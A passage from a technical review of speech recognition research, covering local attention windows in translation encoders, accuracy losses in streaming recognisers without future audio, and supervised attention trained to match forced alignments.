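| Translation into | Full attention | Local attention in layers 4 to 12 |
|---|---|---|
| German | 22.53 ± 0.15 | 22.49 ± 0.11 |
| Spanish | 27.49 ± 0.22 | 27.46 ± 0.12 |
| Italian | 22.98 ± 0.15 | 22.97 ± 0.27 |

The repeated runs make this firmer evidence than a single comparison would, and the differences are far smaller than the variation between seeds. Distant attention in layers 4 to 12 is unnecessary for this level of quality. The original models may still have used some of the 13% to 23% that the windows removed, since the retrained models could have learned to get the same information in the lowest three layers.

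The reach of local windows also adds up across layers, because information can pass through each layer in turn. In the German model, the windows of layers 4 to 12 reach 2, 2, 4, 6, 5, 7, 9, 8 and 10 steps to each side. These nine layers alone therefore give each step access to 53 steps on either side, or 107 steps including itself, out of 166 in an average recording.

Alastruey and colleagues also found that contributions were about equally diagonal in recognition and translation, and concluded that the two tasks use the same amount of context. But they trained each encoder for recognition before training it further for translation, so the translation model may have inherited the pattern.

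### What streaming recognisers lose

In *Leurs livres sont rouges* ("Their books are red"), *leurs* sounds like the singular *leur*, so the verb is the first word that makes the plural audible. A live captioning system that has to write the noun before the verb arrives has no audible cue that it is plural. Streaming recognisers work under this kind of limit, and recent papers have measured how much it worsens recognition.

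The adding up of windows is a practical problem here. If every layer of a 12-layer encoder looks one chunk of 768 milliseconds ahead, the top layer depends on more than nine seconds of later sound. Jia, Tamm and Van hamme (2026), in *Selective Lookahead for Attention-Based Streaming ASR*, prevented this by giving each layer only versions of the future chunks that contain no sound from beyond a fixed limit. They compared a Conformer before and after fine-tuning it to work in chunks, using 95 LibriSpeech recordings:

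| Model | Whole recording | No future chunk | One | Two | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 6.4% | 23.8% | 12.8% | 12.6% | 12.4% |
| After fine-tuning | 5.5% | 9.0% | 7.3% | 7.0% | 6.3% |

Without future chunks, the word error rate rose by 17.4 points before fine-tuning and by 3.5 points after it. Most of the first increase therefore came from how the original model had learned to work, not from a need for the missing sound. Jia and colleagues caution, however, that the two whole-recording figures come from different stages of training. Some of the remaining 3.5 points came from the decoder, which sometimes repeated words at chunk boundaries but never did so with whole recordings, rather than from lost information. The 3.5 points also don't measure the value of all later sound, because a frame at the start of a chunk can still use the rest of that chunk.

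*Typhoon ASR Streaming* (2026) reports a similar contrast for Thai. The character error rate of a full-context model rose from 11.0% to 62.8% when run live with a delay of 1,040 milliseconds, while a model trained for streaming reached 14.1% at the same delay. HuBERT lost little in the live test by Meng and colleagues, also without retraining. But that test scored a phone probe, and a complete recogniser has more parts that unfamiliar context can disrupt.

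A model trained for streaming can still benefit from later sound when it is available. *Oído* (2026) describes a streaming-trained recogniser for a five-dollar microcontroller. With the same weights, its error rate was 6.14% in streaming mode and 3.43% with the full recording, so it does use the additional context.

*Gabor Gabor* (2026), by contrast, tested a recogniser on voice messages and found a word error rate of 16.0% both with no later sound and with up to 480 milliseconds of it. Only 4 of the recogniser's 18 layers have access to future frames, so it may have had little opportunity to learn to use them. Another recogniser in the paper, NVIDIA's Nemotron, improved from 14.0% to 13.3% with later sound on a separate English test, but that test contained only 1,214 words, so the improvement amounts to eight or nine words.

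The benefit of later sound also hadn't levelled off in *VibeVoice-ASR-Streaming Technical Report* (2026), which compared lookaheads of 0, 2 and 4 frames beyond each chunk. The first two frames lowered the average error rate by 1.27 points and the next two by 1.24, and each pair added 0.267 seconds of delay. Accuracy in attributing words to speakers improved more with the second pair than with the first.

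Later sound matters mainly for a minority of words. Jia and colleagues trained a small classifier to decide when the recogniser should wait for more sound. On the full LibriSpeech test set, making 34% of the words wait gave an error rate of 6.5%, the same as making every word wait for four chunks. When the system chose the 34% at random, the rate was 7.0%. The recogniser's uncertainty therefore helps to identify the words that benefit from waiting. Jia and colleagues note that this fails for homophones when the model is confident in the wrong spelling, as a recogniser might be if it wrote *leur livre* by default.

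Flynn and Ragni varied the total length of the recording, rather than limiting future audio as streaming does. They trained models on ten sequence lengths from 10 seconds to an hour, and the best made up to 14.2% fewer errors compared with a short-context model. An error rate of 10% would fall to about 8.6%. Because each model was trained at its own length, unfamiliarity with long or short input can't explain the gain, whereas unfamiliarity does explain most of the losses when models stream without being trained for it.

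### Training attention to match an alignment

Engineers often judge a recogniser during training by whether its cross-attention forms a clean diagonal. Yang and Tang (2022), in *Supervised Attention in Sequence-to-Sequence Models for Speech Recognition*, tested whether such alignment actually improves recognition. Their model has a bidirectional LSTM encoder and an LSTM decoder, and it transcribes newspaper speech into phones. If forced alignment places phone $k$ between frames $s_k$ and $e_k$, the target weights are

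$$\alpha^*_{k,t} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{1}{e_k - s_k} & \text{if } s_k \le t < e_k \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

They added the squared distance from these targets to the usual loss for wrong phones:

$$L = L_{\text{phones}} + \gamma \sum_{k,t} \left(\alpha^*_{k,t} - \alpha_{k,t}\right)^2$$

with $\gamma$ set to 0.5. They also tried targets that divide the recording equally among the phones, which is plainly the wrong alignment. In a third variant, they switched the attention loss off after 15 of the 30 passes through the training data. These are the phone error rates, all with dropout, a standard method against overfitting:

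| Training | dev93 | eval92 |
|---|---|---|
| No attention loss | 15.3% | 11.8% |
| Forced alignment | 10.4% | 7.7% |
| Forced alignment, switched off halfway | 9.5% | 7.3% |
| Equal division | 11.9% | 8.7% |
| Equal division, switched off halfway | 10.8% | 8.0% |
| CTC model without attention | 9.5% | 6.7% |

Supervising attention cut errors by about a third. Much of that gain remained when the supervision used an incorrect alignment that divided the recording into equal parts, so attention doesn't have to closely match the true position of each phone for performance to improve. Equal division at least teaches the model to move forward through the recording, which may be most of what it needs to learn early in training.

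After Yang and Tang switched off the attention loss, the attention weights moved away from the forced alignment and ended up farther from it than at the start of training. The final model still made fewer errors than one supervised throughout. Yang and Tang suggest that the constraint is too strong and that the model tends towards weights of a different shape.

The larger distance doesn't necessarily mean that attention moved to the wrong sounds, because the loss also penalizes sharp peaks. Suppose a long vowel spans four encoder vectors, so that each has a target weight of 0.25. If the model puts all its weight on the last of them, the loss for that row is

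$$3 \times 0.25^2 + 0.75^2 = 0.75$$

Spreading the attention weight evenly over four vectors of a neighbouring phone gives a loss of only $8 \times 0.25^2 = 0.5$, so attention on the wrong phone can have a lower loss than a peak on the right one.

When supervision continued to the end of training, the weights also matched the forced alignment on new recordings. Yang and Tang describe the resulting model as one that adheres to faithful interpretation. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, a match with forced alignment shows plausibility. The experiment compares models trained in different ways, and it doesn't test whether the weights of either an ordinary or a supervised model identify the sounds that led to a prediction. Even a perfect match wouldn't establish this, because the attention loss doesn't constrain what the encoder puts into the vectors that receive the weights.
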